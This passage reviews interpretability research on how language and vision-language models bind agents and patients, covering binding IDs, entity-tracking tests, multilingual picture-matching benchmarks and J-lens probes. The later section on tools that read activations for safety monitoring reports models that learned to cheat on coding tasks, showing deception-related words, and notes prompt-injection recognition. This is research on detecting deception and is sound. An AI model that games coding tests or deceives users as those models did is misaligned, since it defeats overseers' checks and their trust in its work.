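Testing this requires changing the tags without changing the names or countries. Feng and Steinhardt averaged the vectors of many countries that came first in a text, and of many that came second, so that the differences between individual countries cancelled out. The difference between the two averages is country tag 1 minus country tag 0. Adding it to the first country's vector and subtracting it from the second country's vector swaps the two tags. The table shows how often a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters still gave the answer that matched the text.

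| Change to the activations | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the names' tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| The same changes with random vectors | 97–98% | 100% |

A model choosing at random between the two countries would be right about half the time. Scores near zero mean that the model consistently gave each person the other's city. Exchanging both sets of tags makes them match again and restores the correct answers.

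The tags are also fairly general. In a version with three people, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones taken from other tasks. Accuracy was 88% with the task's own tags, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, 47% with tags from short biographies and 31%, about chance, with random vectors. Exchanging tags had a larger effect in larger models, though models used a different mechanism for one question-answering task. A later section covers propositional probes, which build on these findings.

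Addition is enough here because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. A sum of all four vectors would not show who lived where.

A tag works much like the event labels in some tensor product codes, which need a rule for assigning labels. Language models seem to assign tags by order of mention. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found a small set of directions in a model's activations that record whether an entity came first, second or later. Changing the activations along these directions changed which attribute the model paired with the entity.

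### Three ways to find an answer

Two or three pairs are few compared with what a long report contains. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used up to 20 groups of related words and found that order of mention was not enough to explain the models' answers. Their findings are easiest to follow with a passage like this one:

"The guard broke the lamp, the nurse broke the vase, the visitor broke the chair and the porter broke the window."

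A model could answer "What did the porter break?" in three ways:

- The positional mechanism works out that the porter belongs to the fourth group and retrieves the object from that group.
- The lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the word "porter" and retrieves its object.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the word "window" itself, which the model has picked up in an earlier step.

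A question such as "Who broke the window?" shows why a model needs the reflexive mechanism. The vector at "porter" cannot record what the porter broke, because "window" comes later in the text, so a search for a person marked with "window" would fail. Instead, the vector at "window" can hold a pointer back to "porter", which the model can follow.

All three mechanisms normally lead to the same answer, so the researchers used activation patching to separate them. In our example, the model would also read a second text, in which the nurse broke the lamp, the guard the chair, the visitor the vase and the porter the window, and the question "What did the guard break?" follows. The researchers would take the vector at the last token of this text, just before the model retrieves an answer, and insert it while the model answers the question about the porter in the original passage.

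| What the inserted vector carries | Answer from the original passage |
|---|---|
| Position: "second group" | The vase |
| Word: "guard" | The lamp |
| Pointer: "chair" | The chair |
| Nothing that affects the answer | The window |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and two of those models on all ten tasks. The pattern was similar throughout. With 20 groups, position almost completely determined the answer when it indicated the first or last group. In the middle of the list, it accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's answers. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one that position indicated, which suggests that the model represented position only roughly.

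The other two mechanisms are more precise. Models relied mainly on the lexical mechanism to find the last item in a group and on the reflexive mechanism to find the first. The agent usually comes first in an active sentence, so models probably rely heavily on the reflexive mechanism to answer "Who broke the window?"

A formula that combined all three mechanisms predicted the small Gemma model's answers with a similarity score of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula that used only position scored 0.44, worse than assuming every group was equally likely. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) supports part of this account. Using a different method, it found separate signals for order and for particular words in the vectors that attention heads compare.

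The 20% figure comes from an experiment that deliberately set the mechanisms against each other, so it doesn't measure how often models get the middle of a list right. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position agree with one of the other two mechanisms, the model consistently gave the expected answer. Long texts may be riskier, because the lexical mechanism weakened and the positional one became less precise as the researchers put more filler between the groups, up to 10,000 tokens in total. If a model made this kind of error in a long incident report, it would probably mistake someone mentioned near the real attacker for the attacker.

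Accuracy also depends on the number of pairs. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models a list of names, each paired with a task, followed by some distracting text and a question about one name. They looked for the list length at which accuracy fell halfway from the model's single-pair score to chance. Across 29 models with up to 12 billion parameters, this length ranged from 3 pairs to 24, the longest list in that test. Model size did not explain all of the difference. Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters stayed between 3 and 6 pairs, whereas a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion reached 24.

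Lack of room is again an unlikely cause, especially since each pair has its own tokens here. The weaker models probably write or use the tags poorly.

### When a weapon changes hands

Suppose the guard has a knife and gives it to the visitor, who later stabs the nurse. A reader would normally keep track of who has the knife as the story goes on. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same, using objects in seven boxes. Each text listed the contents of the boxes, then gave instructions such as "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1", and ended with an unfinished sentence about the contents of one box.

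The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe on the vector at the last word. One kind predicted the location of each object, whichever box the question was about. In CodeLlama-13B, these probes were right less than 30% of the time for objects the text had mentioned, compared with about 12% for guessing. The other kind predicted only whether an object was in the box the question named. These were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

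The model therefore seems to have no complete, up-to-date list of what is where, at least in a form that a linear probe can read. Probing did no better at the full stop after the last instruction, before the question had named a box. This test matters because by the last word the model needs the contents of only one box. The box's earlier contents did not show up in earlier layers, so the model did not work through the changes one layer at a time. It apparently collects the relevant sentences all at once when the question arrives.

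Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, reached a similar conclusion about exchanges. Four Gemma and Llama models read that Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and then read an instruction to swap the two. The models kept the original pairs instead of storing new ones. When asked about Box R, they looked up what had originally been in Box S. Patches at the end of the question changed the answer more than patches at the end of the swap instruction. In one Gemma model, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough for 89% accuracy, while random sets of the same size reached 34%.

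If stories about people work the same way, the model may not have computed that the visitor has the knife by the time it reaches the stabbing. A safety tool that searched the activations at that point for "the visitor is armed" could find nothing, even though the model would answer correctly if asked who had the knife.

Removal causes more serious problems. Tang and colleagues found that CodeLlama-13B marks a removed object with a tag that makes the model less likely to name it later. The tag doesn't record which box the object came from. This works if there is only one such object and it never returns, so the researchers designed three tests in which it should fail. The table pairs each test with a comparable story about a knife, although the tests themselves used only boxes. The percentages show how often the model wrongly treated the object as gone.

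| Test with boxes | Comparable story | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that does not contain it | Someone tries to take a knife from the guard, but the visitor has it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill, and the text removes one | The guard and the visitor each have a knife, and the guard loses one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and then puts it in another box | The guard drops the knife and the visitor picks it up | 62% | 1% |

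Erasing the tag corrected between 59% and 74% of the errors in the first two tests, which is good evidence that the tag caused them. It corrected only 24% of CodeLlama's errors in the third test. Tang and colleagues suggest that this test also requires the model to get the order of events right, which erasing a tag cannot help with. The larger model made almost no errors in the third test, so it may also make few errors on a simple handover. Two people with the same kind of weapon would be a harder case. A model that loses track of the second knife could describe an armed attacker as unarmed.

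The models in these tests had to answer immediately. Many current chatbots first write out intermediate steps, which could include who has the knife after each event. Tang and colleagues think this helps because the model then has to track changes over shorter stretches of text.

A story may also describe what someone wrongly believes, for example that the guard still has the knife. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studied texts in which a cup was blue in reality but green in a painting, a film or someone's belief. In three models with about 3 billion parameters, it found a small set of directions that controls the colour in the model's answer. Directions learned from one kind of context also worked for the others. This suggests that models use the same kind of tag to separate fact from belief and fiction, though the experiments covered colours rather than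 attacks.

### When both participants are people

Most of these tasks do not require a model to know who the agent is. In eight of the ten tasks that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used, people do something with things or places, such as filling a cup with beer or driving a taxi to the park. The names and the things come from separate lists, so no person is the patient. A model can answer "Who filled the cup?" by finding the person in the same group as the cup, because only a person could have filled it. In research by Prakash and colleagues, which Steele and colleagues summarise, people also act on containers, as in "Bob fills a jar with beer".

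This shortcut fails for "The guard struck the nurse, the nurse struck the visitor and the visitor struck the porter," because the nurse belongs to both the first group and the second. The questions "Who struck the nurse?" and "Whom did the nurse strike?" both mention the nurse, but the answer to the first is the guard and the answer to the second is the visitor. Searching for the word "nurse" finds both events, so the model also needs to know the nurse's role in each. Even with a single event, a tag that only groups the guard with the nurse would be the same if the nurse had struck the guard.

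The binding ID mechanism could carry this information, because the name tag and the country tag with the same number are different vectors. A model could use one kind of tag for agents and the other for patients. But in Feng and Steinhardt's main task, the name always came before the country, so the tags could equally differ because of word order or because one marks a person and the other a place.

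*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) describes a richer version of the mechanism, using passages in which each person had several attributes, such as a city of birth and a current home. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the vectors for the attributes formed a grid, with one direction corresponding to the order of the people and the other to the order of the relations. Moving a vector to another cell of the grid changed the models' answers as predicted, while changes in random directions had little effect.

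A grid like this could in principle keep "struck" and "was struck by" in separate columns. But Dai and colleagues say they did not study how a model assigns grid positions when an entity's role changes within a text. In "the guard struck the nurse and the nurse called the doctor", for example, the nurse is first an attribute of the guard's action and then the person who acts.

No published study appears to have tested binding IDs or the three retrieval mechanisms on events in which either person could be the agent. The closest is Zhang and McCoy's patching experiment with active and passive sentences, but it used only one event at a time. A direct test could start with "The guard struck the nurse. The porter struck the visitor." If the tags work for events, swapping the nurse's tag with the visitor's should make the model answer that the guard struck the visitor. A second change, swapping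 the guard's kind of tag with the nurse's, would test whether the tags also record roles. If they do, the model should answer that the nurse struck the guard. The test would also need passive sentences, to separate the agent from the person mentioned first.

Training data may affect the result. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on a task like Feng and Steinhardt's. Exchanging the tags changed the answer as predicted 100% of the time when words could appear as either entity or attribute in training, but only 44% of the time when each word always had the same role. In a related task, the networks had to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB. Networks trained on only 100 words, each always in the same role, failed when the researchers reversed the roles, but networks trained with larger vocabularies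 succeeded even though their words had also had fixed roles.

Language models learn from far more varied text, in which guards and nurses both hit people and get hit. This variety should favour tags that work for any participant. The results are more worrying for words that nearly always appear in one role, such as "toddler" in reports of assaults, because a model could learn to infer the role from the word instead of from the sentence.

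## Tests with pictures and video

A picture of a guard pushing a nurse has no grammatical subject or word order. Researchers can keep the picture the same and change only the sentence that describes it, so that the agent is not always the first noun. Most of the text experiments lacked this check because they used only active sentences.

Vision-language models take both pictures and text. Their vision encoder divides a picture into small patches and turns each patch into one or more vectors, which a language model processes along with the vectors for the words. Such models have long struggled with relations. Winoground, a test from 2022, uses pairs of captions that contain the same words but reverse a relation, and VALSE and ARO test for similar weaknesses. But a single score for matching captions to pictures does not show whether a model's errors come from how it processes the picture, how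 it processes the sentence or how it compares them.

### Matching a sentence to a picture

*ROLECUE* (Abtahi and Maksud, 2026) tested these steps separately, using 192 generated pictures of two men, one in a red shirt and one in blue. In each picture, one man does one of 12 actions to the other, ranging from hugging and feeding to pushing and kicking. For every action, the agent wears red in half the pictures and stands on the left in half, so neither colour nor position indicates which man is the agent.

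The sentences are in German, Turkish, Japanese, English, Korean and Bangla, and each has a version that names the agent first and a version that names the patient first. English uses the passive to name the patient first, as in "blue is pushed by red". German can use articles to show the roles instead. "Den Wächter schlug der Pfleger" begins with the guard but means "the nurse struck the guard", because "den" marks the patient and "der" the agent. The nurse is still the subject of this sentence, whereas the agent in an English passive is neither the first noun nor the subject.

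The models had to determine which man performs the action in the picture, which man performs it according to the sentence, and whether the sentence matches the picture. In the matching task, half the sentences are correct and half reverse the roles.

Models are sometimes biased towards answer A or B regardless of what it stands for, so Abtahi and Maksud asked every question twice with the letters swapped. For most models they averaged the two results. Suppose a model is biased towards A by 2 points and leans towards "yes" by 1. Its total for "yes" is then 2 + 1 = 3 when A means "yes", and −2 + 1 = −1 when B does. Averaging cancels the bias towards A and leaves 1, so the answer counts as "yes".

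The table shows some of the most striking results. In the Qwen and InternVL names, the last number is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Sentences | Finds agent in picture | Finds agent in sentence | Matches the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Japanese, agent first | 99.0% | 100% | 63.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Japanese, patient first | 99.4% | 100% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | German, patient first | 99.4% | 36.4% | 18.8% |
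| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | German, patient first | 100% | 15.6% | 6.8% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | Turkish, patient first | 100% | 1.4% | 6.0% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | Bangla, patient first | 100% | 12.5% | 10.8% |

Qwen3-VL-32B, by contrast, found the agent in 99.5% of the pictures and in every patient-first sentence. Its matching was nearly perfect in all six languages.

For every model except Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures in the table leave out pictures of chasing, because the other models could not reliably tell who was chasing whom. InternVL3.5-8B got 6.2% of the chasing pictures right. A still picture of a chase can be ambiguous, which matters for any system that looks for threats in photographs.

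### What a score far below chance means

Several kinds of failure can produce a low matching score. For patient-first sentences, and assuming that the model reads the picture correctly, they look like this:

| What the model does | Accepts correct sentences | Accepts reversed sentences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the sentence correctly | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always answers "yes" | 100% | 100% | 50% |
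| Takes the first noun for the agent | 0% | 100% | 0% |

A score near 50% may mean that the model is guessing, but a score near zero means that it consistently picks the wrong agent. If a model treats the first noun as the agent in a share p of the sentences and makes no other mistakes, its score is 1 − p. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's score of 18.8% in German would then mean that it reversed the roles about 81% of the time. Guessing on the 352 German decisions would almost never give a score below 40%.

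The same model also reversed the roles in most of the German sentences when it had no picture, so the problem starts with reading the sentence. Yet it found the agent in every patient-first sentence in the other five languages, including the English passives. It seems to fall back on treating the first noun as the agent when it fails to use the grammatical cue, in this case the German articles.

MiniCPM's even lower scores are weaker evidence of reversal. Abtahi and Maksud could not average its preferences, so they counted an answer as correct only if the model got both versions of the question right. Random answers would score 25%, and always choosing A would score 0%. MiniCPM did well on many agent-first sentences, so it cannot have chosen the same letter throughout, but it may have done so on patient-first sentences it failed to parse.

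When asked only about the sentence, Qwen3-VL-8B found the agent in just 4 of 24 English passives (16.7%). It did much better when it had to match the same kind of sentence to a picture. A model may therefore fail a direct question about who acted and still use the roles correctly in another task. We can't tell from these errors whether the model was choosing the first noun or the subject, because in these passives they are the same noun.

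### When a model says yes too often

Qwen3-VL-8B's trouble with Japanese seems different, because it identified the agent almost perfectly in both the pictures and the sentences. When Abtahi and Maksud compared its separate answers for the picture and the sentence outside the model, the result was right 99.0% of the time, compared with 63.3% when the model did the matching itself.

A bias towards "yes" explains much of the gap, so the gap alone does not show that the model cannot combine two correct judgements. The model accepted 84.1% of all the sentences in this condition. Together with its score of 63.3%, this implies that it accepted about 97% of the correct sentences and 71% of the reversed ones, so nearly all its errors were false acceptances. If a model with this bias had to check incident reports against photographs, it would approve most of the reports that named the victim as the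 attacker.

InternVL3.5-8B had an even stronger bias with patient-first Japanese sentences, accepting 99.4% of the correct ones and 90.3% of the reversed ones. Abtahi and Maksud then changed the score threshold for counting the model's answer as "yes". They chose the threshold using ten of the actions and tested it on the remaining one. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 87.8%, so the model's scores contained much more information about the roles than its answers did. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had the most extreme bias. In several languages it accepted almost every sentence, and its accuracy was about 50%.

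Extra instructions did not reliably help. Abtahi and Maksud warned the models about unusual word order, or told them to identify both agents before answering. On a set of Japanese agent-first items, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 62.5% to 55.2% with the warning and to 54.2% with the other instruction. But the models had to answer with a single letter, so they could not write down the two agents first. Asking separate questions and comparing the answers with ordinary software is a more promising fix, but it only works if the model reads the sentence correctly, so it would not help Qwen2.5-VL-32B in German.

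### Mixing up people in a video

The men in ROLECUE are alone and wear different colours. *ActionLens* (Faure, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on much less tidy scenes, in short clips from 64 films. In one of its five tasks, a red box follows one person and a blue box follows another. The model must say what the person in the blue box is doing, and one of the three wrong options is what the person in the red box is doing.

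If a model chose among the wrong options at random, 33.3% of its errors would name the other person's action. The actual share was higher for 13 of the 16 models whose errors Faure and colleagues analysed. The middle column below shows each model's error rate multiplied by its actual share.

| Model | Right action | Other person's action | Other person's action as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
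| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 51.7% | 25.8% | 53.4% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 34.0% | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.7% | 14.5% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.4% | 12.0% | 28.1% |

LLaVA-Video-7B named the right person's action and the other person's about equally often, as if it represented the clip only as a bag of concepts. VideoLLaMA3-7B named the right person's action twice as often as the other person's, so it bound actions to people to some extent. If a model recognised both actions perfectly but could not bind them to people, all its errors would name the other person's action. For every model, the share of errors that did so was far below 100%, so the models often failed to recognise the actions too.

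A smaller trial with volleyball videos did not find the same excess. Three models chose the other person's action in 16.0% to 23.9% of their errors, less often than if they had chosen at random. Faure and colleagues generated these 500 questions automatically and had not yet checked them as carefully as the main set, so it is unclear whether the difference comes from the sport or from the questions.

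Accuracy also depends on how the question identifies a person. InternVL3.5-8B was right 58.7% of the time with boxes, 52.7% with descriptions such as "leftmost person" and 39.5% with only the numerical coordinates of a box. A moderator who asks about "the man on the left" may therefore get less accurate answers than these tests with boxes suggest.

Most of these questions are about who is doing which action, and the two people need not be acting on each other. One may be carrying a bag while the other watches. Mixing up who is doing what is a different error from reversing an agent and a patient, but it would be just as serious if one person were hitting someone and the other were trying to help.

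### Location as a tag

Language models can use matching tags to keep several people in a text apart. Vision-language models seem to use location in a similar way. Assouel, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Symbolic Mechanisms*, showed models a few coloured shapes and gave them an unfinished description, such as "This image contains a red square, a blue circle and a". The model had to name the missing object, here a green triangle. It appeared to do this in three steps:

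1. Some attention heads find the locations of the objects that the text has already mentioned.
2. Other heads select the location of the object that is still missing.
3. A third group uses this location to look up the object's colour and shape.

In Qwen2-VL, the vector at the last word mainly reflected the missing object's location in layers 18 to 21 and its colour and shape in layers 23 to 26. To test whether the model relied on the location, Assouel and colleagues averaged the outputs of the relevant heads over many pictures to get a tag for the left object and a tag for the right one. They then edited the heads' output for new pictures:

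new output = output + α × (left tag − right tag)

The number α sets the strength of the edit. If the missing object was on the right, the edit should make the model describe the one on the left. In realistic pictures of two coloured animals, these edits worked more than 79% of the time in all seven models and at each of the three steps, although the researchers had picked the strengths that worked best. Kang, Chen and colleagues also found that changing "spatial IDs" in the vectors for words affects how vision-language models reason about location.

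When objects shared colours or shapes, the tags were weaker and the models made more mistakes. Assouel and colleagues tried to repair these errors by inserting tags taken from pictures with distinct objects. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) attributes similar errors in visual search, such as looking for a green T among green Ls and red Ts, to interference between overlapping representations, a form of crosstalk.

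| Model | Distinct objects | Objects that share features | The same, with inserted tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 70.3% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 75.0% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 91.2% | 69.0% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.9% | 51.2% | 62.3% |

The repair closed between 11% and 50% of the gap. In the first version of the study, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) closed about half of it in Qwen2-VL-7B with a similar method. Weak tags are therefore one cause of the errors, but probably not the only one, because most of the gap remained in three of the four models even though the inserted tag gave the missing object's location. Either the inserted tags were too imprecise or the models also had trouble looking up the features at the right location.

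*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) traced most of the location information to the vision encoder, with the language model as a backup. The information also extended into the background. Swapping whole strips of the picture around two squares reliably changed the model's answer, while swapping only the patches that showed the squares did not. Strengthening the location signal in ordinary photographs corrected 40% of one small model's errors about where things were and 54% of another's, compared with 10% and 13% for random changes. The researchers chose the strength separately for each photograph, so these figures are probably somewhat too high.

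In a picture of a fight, a location tag could help a model link a red shirt to the raised fist at the same location. But these experiments used shapes, animals and objects that did nothing to each other. To find the agent, a model must also work out from posture and contact who is acting on whom. If shared features weaken the tags for people too, two guards in the same uniform should be harder to keep apart than ROLECUE's men in red and blue.

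### How long such failures may last

The ROLECUE results suggest that reversed roles in simple pictures are a temporary problem. Qwen2.5-VL-32B fails on German, but the newer Qwen3-VL-32B, which is the same size, does not. The 38-billion-parameter InternVL3.5 model scored at least 90% on patient-first matching in every language, while the 8-billion-parameter version scored 54.5% in Japanese. The three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that Abtahi and Maksud tested generally scored highly, with some variation between languages.

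Progress on video is harder to judge. People answered 92.4% of the ActionLens questions about the person in the blue box correctly, and GPT-5.2 answered 76.0% correctly. GPT-5.2 was released in December 2025, so newer models may well have closed some of this gap. Among the open models, newer training sometimes mattered more than size. A small Gemma 4 model beat a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters by 10 percentage points on this task, while the Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion parameters beat the one with 4 billion by less than 2 points.

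Small models may remain in use long after the best ones have stopped making these mistakes, because they are cheaper to run on millions of pictures. They can make errors in only one language or with only one word order. A moderation system that handles English passives perfectly could still mistake victims for attackers in German, so its developers would need to test it with role-reversed pairs in every language it serves.

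## Whether tools that read a model's internal states show who acts on whom

Most of the tests described so far relied on a model's answers. That works only if the model answers honestly, so safety researchers also build tools that read a model's activations. Such a tool often has to distinguish who acts on whom. For example, a model that intends to trick its user is dangerous, whereas one that has noticed its user trying to trick it may be working as it should. Both cases involve the same concepts, and only the roles differ.

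### Words that a model is disposed to say

Researchers at Anthropic introduced one of these tools, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use it to translate a vector from the residual stream into a ranked list of words. They build the lens for one layer in three steps:

1. They calculate how small changes to the layer's vector at one token would change the final layer's vectors at that token and all later ones. The table of these effects is the Jacobian.
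2. They average the Jacobians over many tokens in a thousand texts, which gives a single matrix J.
3. They multiply J by the model's own output matrix W, which turns a final-layer vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary.

For an activation h, this gives

word scores = W · norm(J · h)

where "norm" rescales the vector. Averaging over many texts picks out words that the model might say if the occasion arose, even if it is about to say something else.

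Each word now has its own direction in the residual stream, its lens vector v. The J-space consists of all sums of a few lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights:

J-space part of h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ

The vocabulary has more words than the stream has dimensions, so these sums could reproduce far more of each activation if k were not limited. With the limit, the J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

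This small part strongly affects some kinds of reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", and the lens showed "spider" while the model was processing the text, which never mentions a spider. When the researchers swapped the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", the answer became "6". They also tested fuller representations of the unspoken concept in 90 questions of this kind. Swapping only the J-space part of the representation changed the answer as intended 61% of the time, while swapping the rest did so 28% of the time.

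The lens has also revealed signs of deception, but the words it lists do not show who is deceiving whom. The reader has to infer that from where the words appear. In models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, the lens showed words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of answers to ordinary requests. The researchers read these words at the token "I", so it is natural to attribute the deception to the model. The lens also picked up a model's recognition of a prompt injection, an instruction that somebody hides in a text to trick the model.

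Gurnee and colleagues discuss this limitation under the heading "Beyond a bag of concepts". A list with "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the three concepts are related. The researchers think it plausible that the model organises these concepts into relations and roles that the lens cannot show, and leave the question to future work.

### Looking for roles in the J-space

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this with Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. They used 2,400 sentences per model, in 600 families of four. Each family has a target person, who appears as agent and as patient, and in first and second place. After each sentence came a question such as "Who treated someone?". The researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible answers, using log-odds = log(P(doctor) / P(lawyer)). In one family, the target is the doctor:

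| Sentence | Doctor's role | P(doctor) | P(lawyer) | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer | Agent | 0.994 | 0.0002 | 8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor | Agent | 0.995 | 0.0002 | 8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer | Patient | 0.267 | 0.726 | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor | Patient | 0.085 | 0.909 | −2.38 |

The model gets all four right, though it is less confident when the doctor is the one being treated, perhaps because doctors usually do the treating. The study used active and passive sentences, clefts ("it was the doctor who…"), relative clauses and sentences about giving. The main experiments covered three pairs of people: doctor and nurse, teacher and student, and driver and passenger.

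The researchers then trained linear probes to tell whether the target was the agent. They took the vectors from about three quarters of the way through each model and split each vector into a J-space part, built from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. For comparison, they also reduced the full vectors to 16 random dimensions. The table gives the range of scores across the three models. Guessing would score 50%.

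| What the probe reads | Known pairs, last token | New pair, last token | New pair, at the target's own token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 97.5–98.9% | 28.3% | 59.4–64.4% |
| Remainder | 94.9–98.4% | 28.1% | 60.3–62.6% |
| Random dimensions | 58.9–64.3% | 31.3–33.0% (Gemma-3-12B only) | 57.5–71.3% |
| J-space part | 57.3–58.7% | 32.0% | 51.0–52.4% |

The first column contains the main result. At the end of the sentence, a probe on the residual stream finds the agent almost every time, but a probe on the J-space part does slightly worse than one on random dimensions. A toy example can produce the same pattern. Suppose the lens vectors for "guard" and "nurse" are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the third entry of the stream is 1 if the guard acts and −1 if the nurse does. The two role-reversed sentences then have different vectors, (2, 2, 1) and (2, 2, −1), but the same J-space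 part, (2, 2, 0).

The near-perfect scores for the full stream also add to the evidence from earlier sections, because most of those experiments used only active sentences, whereas here the target is often the subject or the agent but not both. However, the probes had apparently seen the same people and constructions in training, so they may have learned a separate cue for each construction. Dawlah and colleagues describe only how they tested new pairs, so it is unclear how similar the training and test sentences were for known pairs.

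More flexible probes also failed to recover who acts on whom from the J-space. A quadratic probe, which can multiply entries of the vector together and so detect some patterns that a linear probe misses, scored 52.2% on Qwen and 44.9% on Gemma-3-12B. Other layers gave similar results.

The J-space may still contain roles in some cases. The question about who acted came after the sentence, so it could not affect the vectors that the probes read. Gurnee and colleagues found that some information enters the J-space only when a task calls for it. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in roughly the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. Roles may likewise stay outside the J-space while the model reads and enter it when the model needs them for an answer.

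The other reason is that the sentences were artificial. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, the strongest lens words included "sentence", "noun", "Passive" and "pronoun", mixed with noise, so the model seems to have treated the sentences partly as grammar examples. A real message about an assault might bring other words, such as "victim", into the J-space. If "victim" appeared at "nurse" and not at "guard", its position would show who was hurt.

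### Why the probes failed on new people

A probe that has learned what an agent is should also work for people it has not seen. At the last token, however, even the probes on the full stream were right only 28.3% of the time for a new pair, far below chance. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to the way they set up the probes, because below-chance accuracy occurred with every source. The J-space score was also the same, 32.0%, in all three models.

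The tensor product code from the second section suggests an explanation. At the last token, "the target is the agent" means "the doctor acted" for one pair and "the driver acted" for another. Nothing tells the probe which member of a new pair is the target. With guard = (2, 1) and nurse = (1, 3), the difference between the two role-reversed sentences points in the direction

(guard − nurse) ⊗ (agent − patient) = [[1, −1], [−2, 2]]

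A probe for "the guard acted" can multiply each entry of a sentence's code by the matching entry of [[1, −1], [−2, 2]] and add the results. The total is 5 for [[2, 1], [1, 3]], where the guard acts, and −5 for [[1, 2], [3, 1]], where the nurse acts.

For a new pair, porter = (0, 2) and visitor = (2, 1), the probe scores −4 when the porter acts and 4 when the visitor acts. It would be wrong every time if the researchers chose the porter as the target and right every time if they chose the visitor. Yet the code binds both pairs perfectly and uses the same agent role for both. The failure at the last token is therefore poor evidence against a general agent role in these models.

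Probing at the target's own token is a fairer test, because the probe only has to classify whether that person acts. But these models process text from left to right, so a probe at "doctor" must produce the same output for "the doctor treated the lawyer" and "the doctor was treated by the lawyer", and is correct for exactly one of them. If this applies whenever the target comes first, no probe can score above 75%. The 59.4–64.4% for the full stream would then correspond to about 69–79% on sentences that mention the target second.

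Those scores suggest that a general record of agents exists but is hard for a probe to learn from two pairs of people. In Qwen, 16 random dimensions transferred better than the full stream (71.3% compared with 59.4%), which suggests that the full-stream probe had overfitted to particular people. The J-space part again stayed close to chance, so this test supports the main result and avoids the problem that affects the last token.

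### Pushing the answer and removing the J-space

Dawlah and colleagues also changed the activations to see whether the models' answers changed. In the first experiment, they pushed the vector at the target's token towards "agent" or "patient". A push can change the answer by changing which person the model represents as the agent, or only by making the model more likely to say "doctor".

To separate the two, the researchers looked at the gap between agent and patient sentences. In the doctor's family, the log-odds average 8.56 for the agent sentences and −1.69 for the patient sentences, a gap of 10.25. The binding score is

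score = −(change in gap after a push towards agent + change in gap after a push towards patient) / 2

If a push adds 1 to the log-odds of all four sentences, the gap stays the same and the score is 0. If one push raises the log-odds of only the patient sentences by 4, and the opposite push lowers those of only the agent sentences by 4, each push shrinks the gap by 4 and the score is 4.

The table shows the results for Gemma-3-27B-IT. The control push uses a direction for someone who is not in the sentence, such as a farmer.

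| Strength of push | Average shift in log-odds | Binding score | Score for control push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.328 | −0.013 | −0.016 |
| 128 | 0.645 | −0.057 | −0.056 |
| 256 | 1.255 | −0.181 | −0.216 |

Stronger pushes changed the answers more, but did not produce a positive binding score or clearly differ from the control. In Gemma-3-12B, the pushes moved the log-odds by 0.94 in one direction and 0.99 in the other, again without affecting binding. In Qwen, they did not steer the answers in this way.

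The choice of direction may explain this failure. The researchers calculated the direction that would most increase the model's preference for one name over the other as the answer, averaged over agent and patient sentences. That direction could represent the doctor as the agent, but it could equally just make the model more likely to answer "doctor". It was also not necessarily confined to the J-space, so the result provides little evidence about the J-space in particular.

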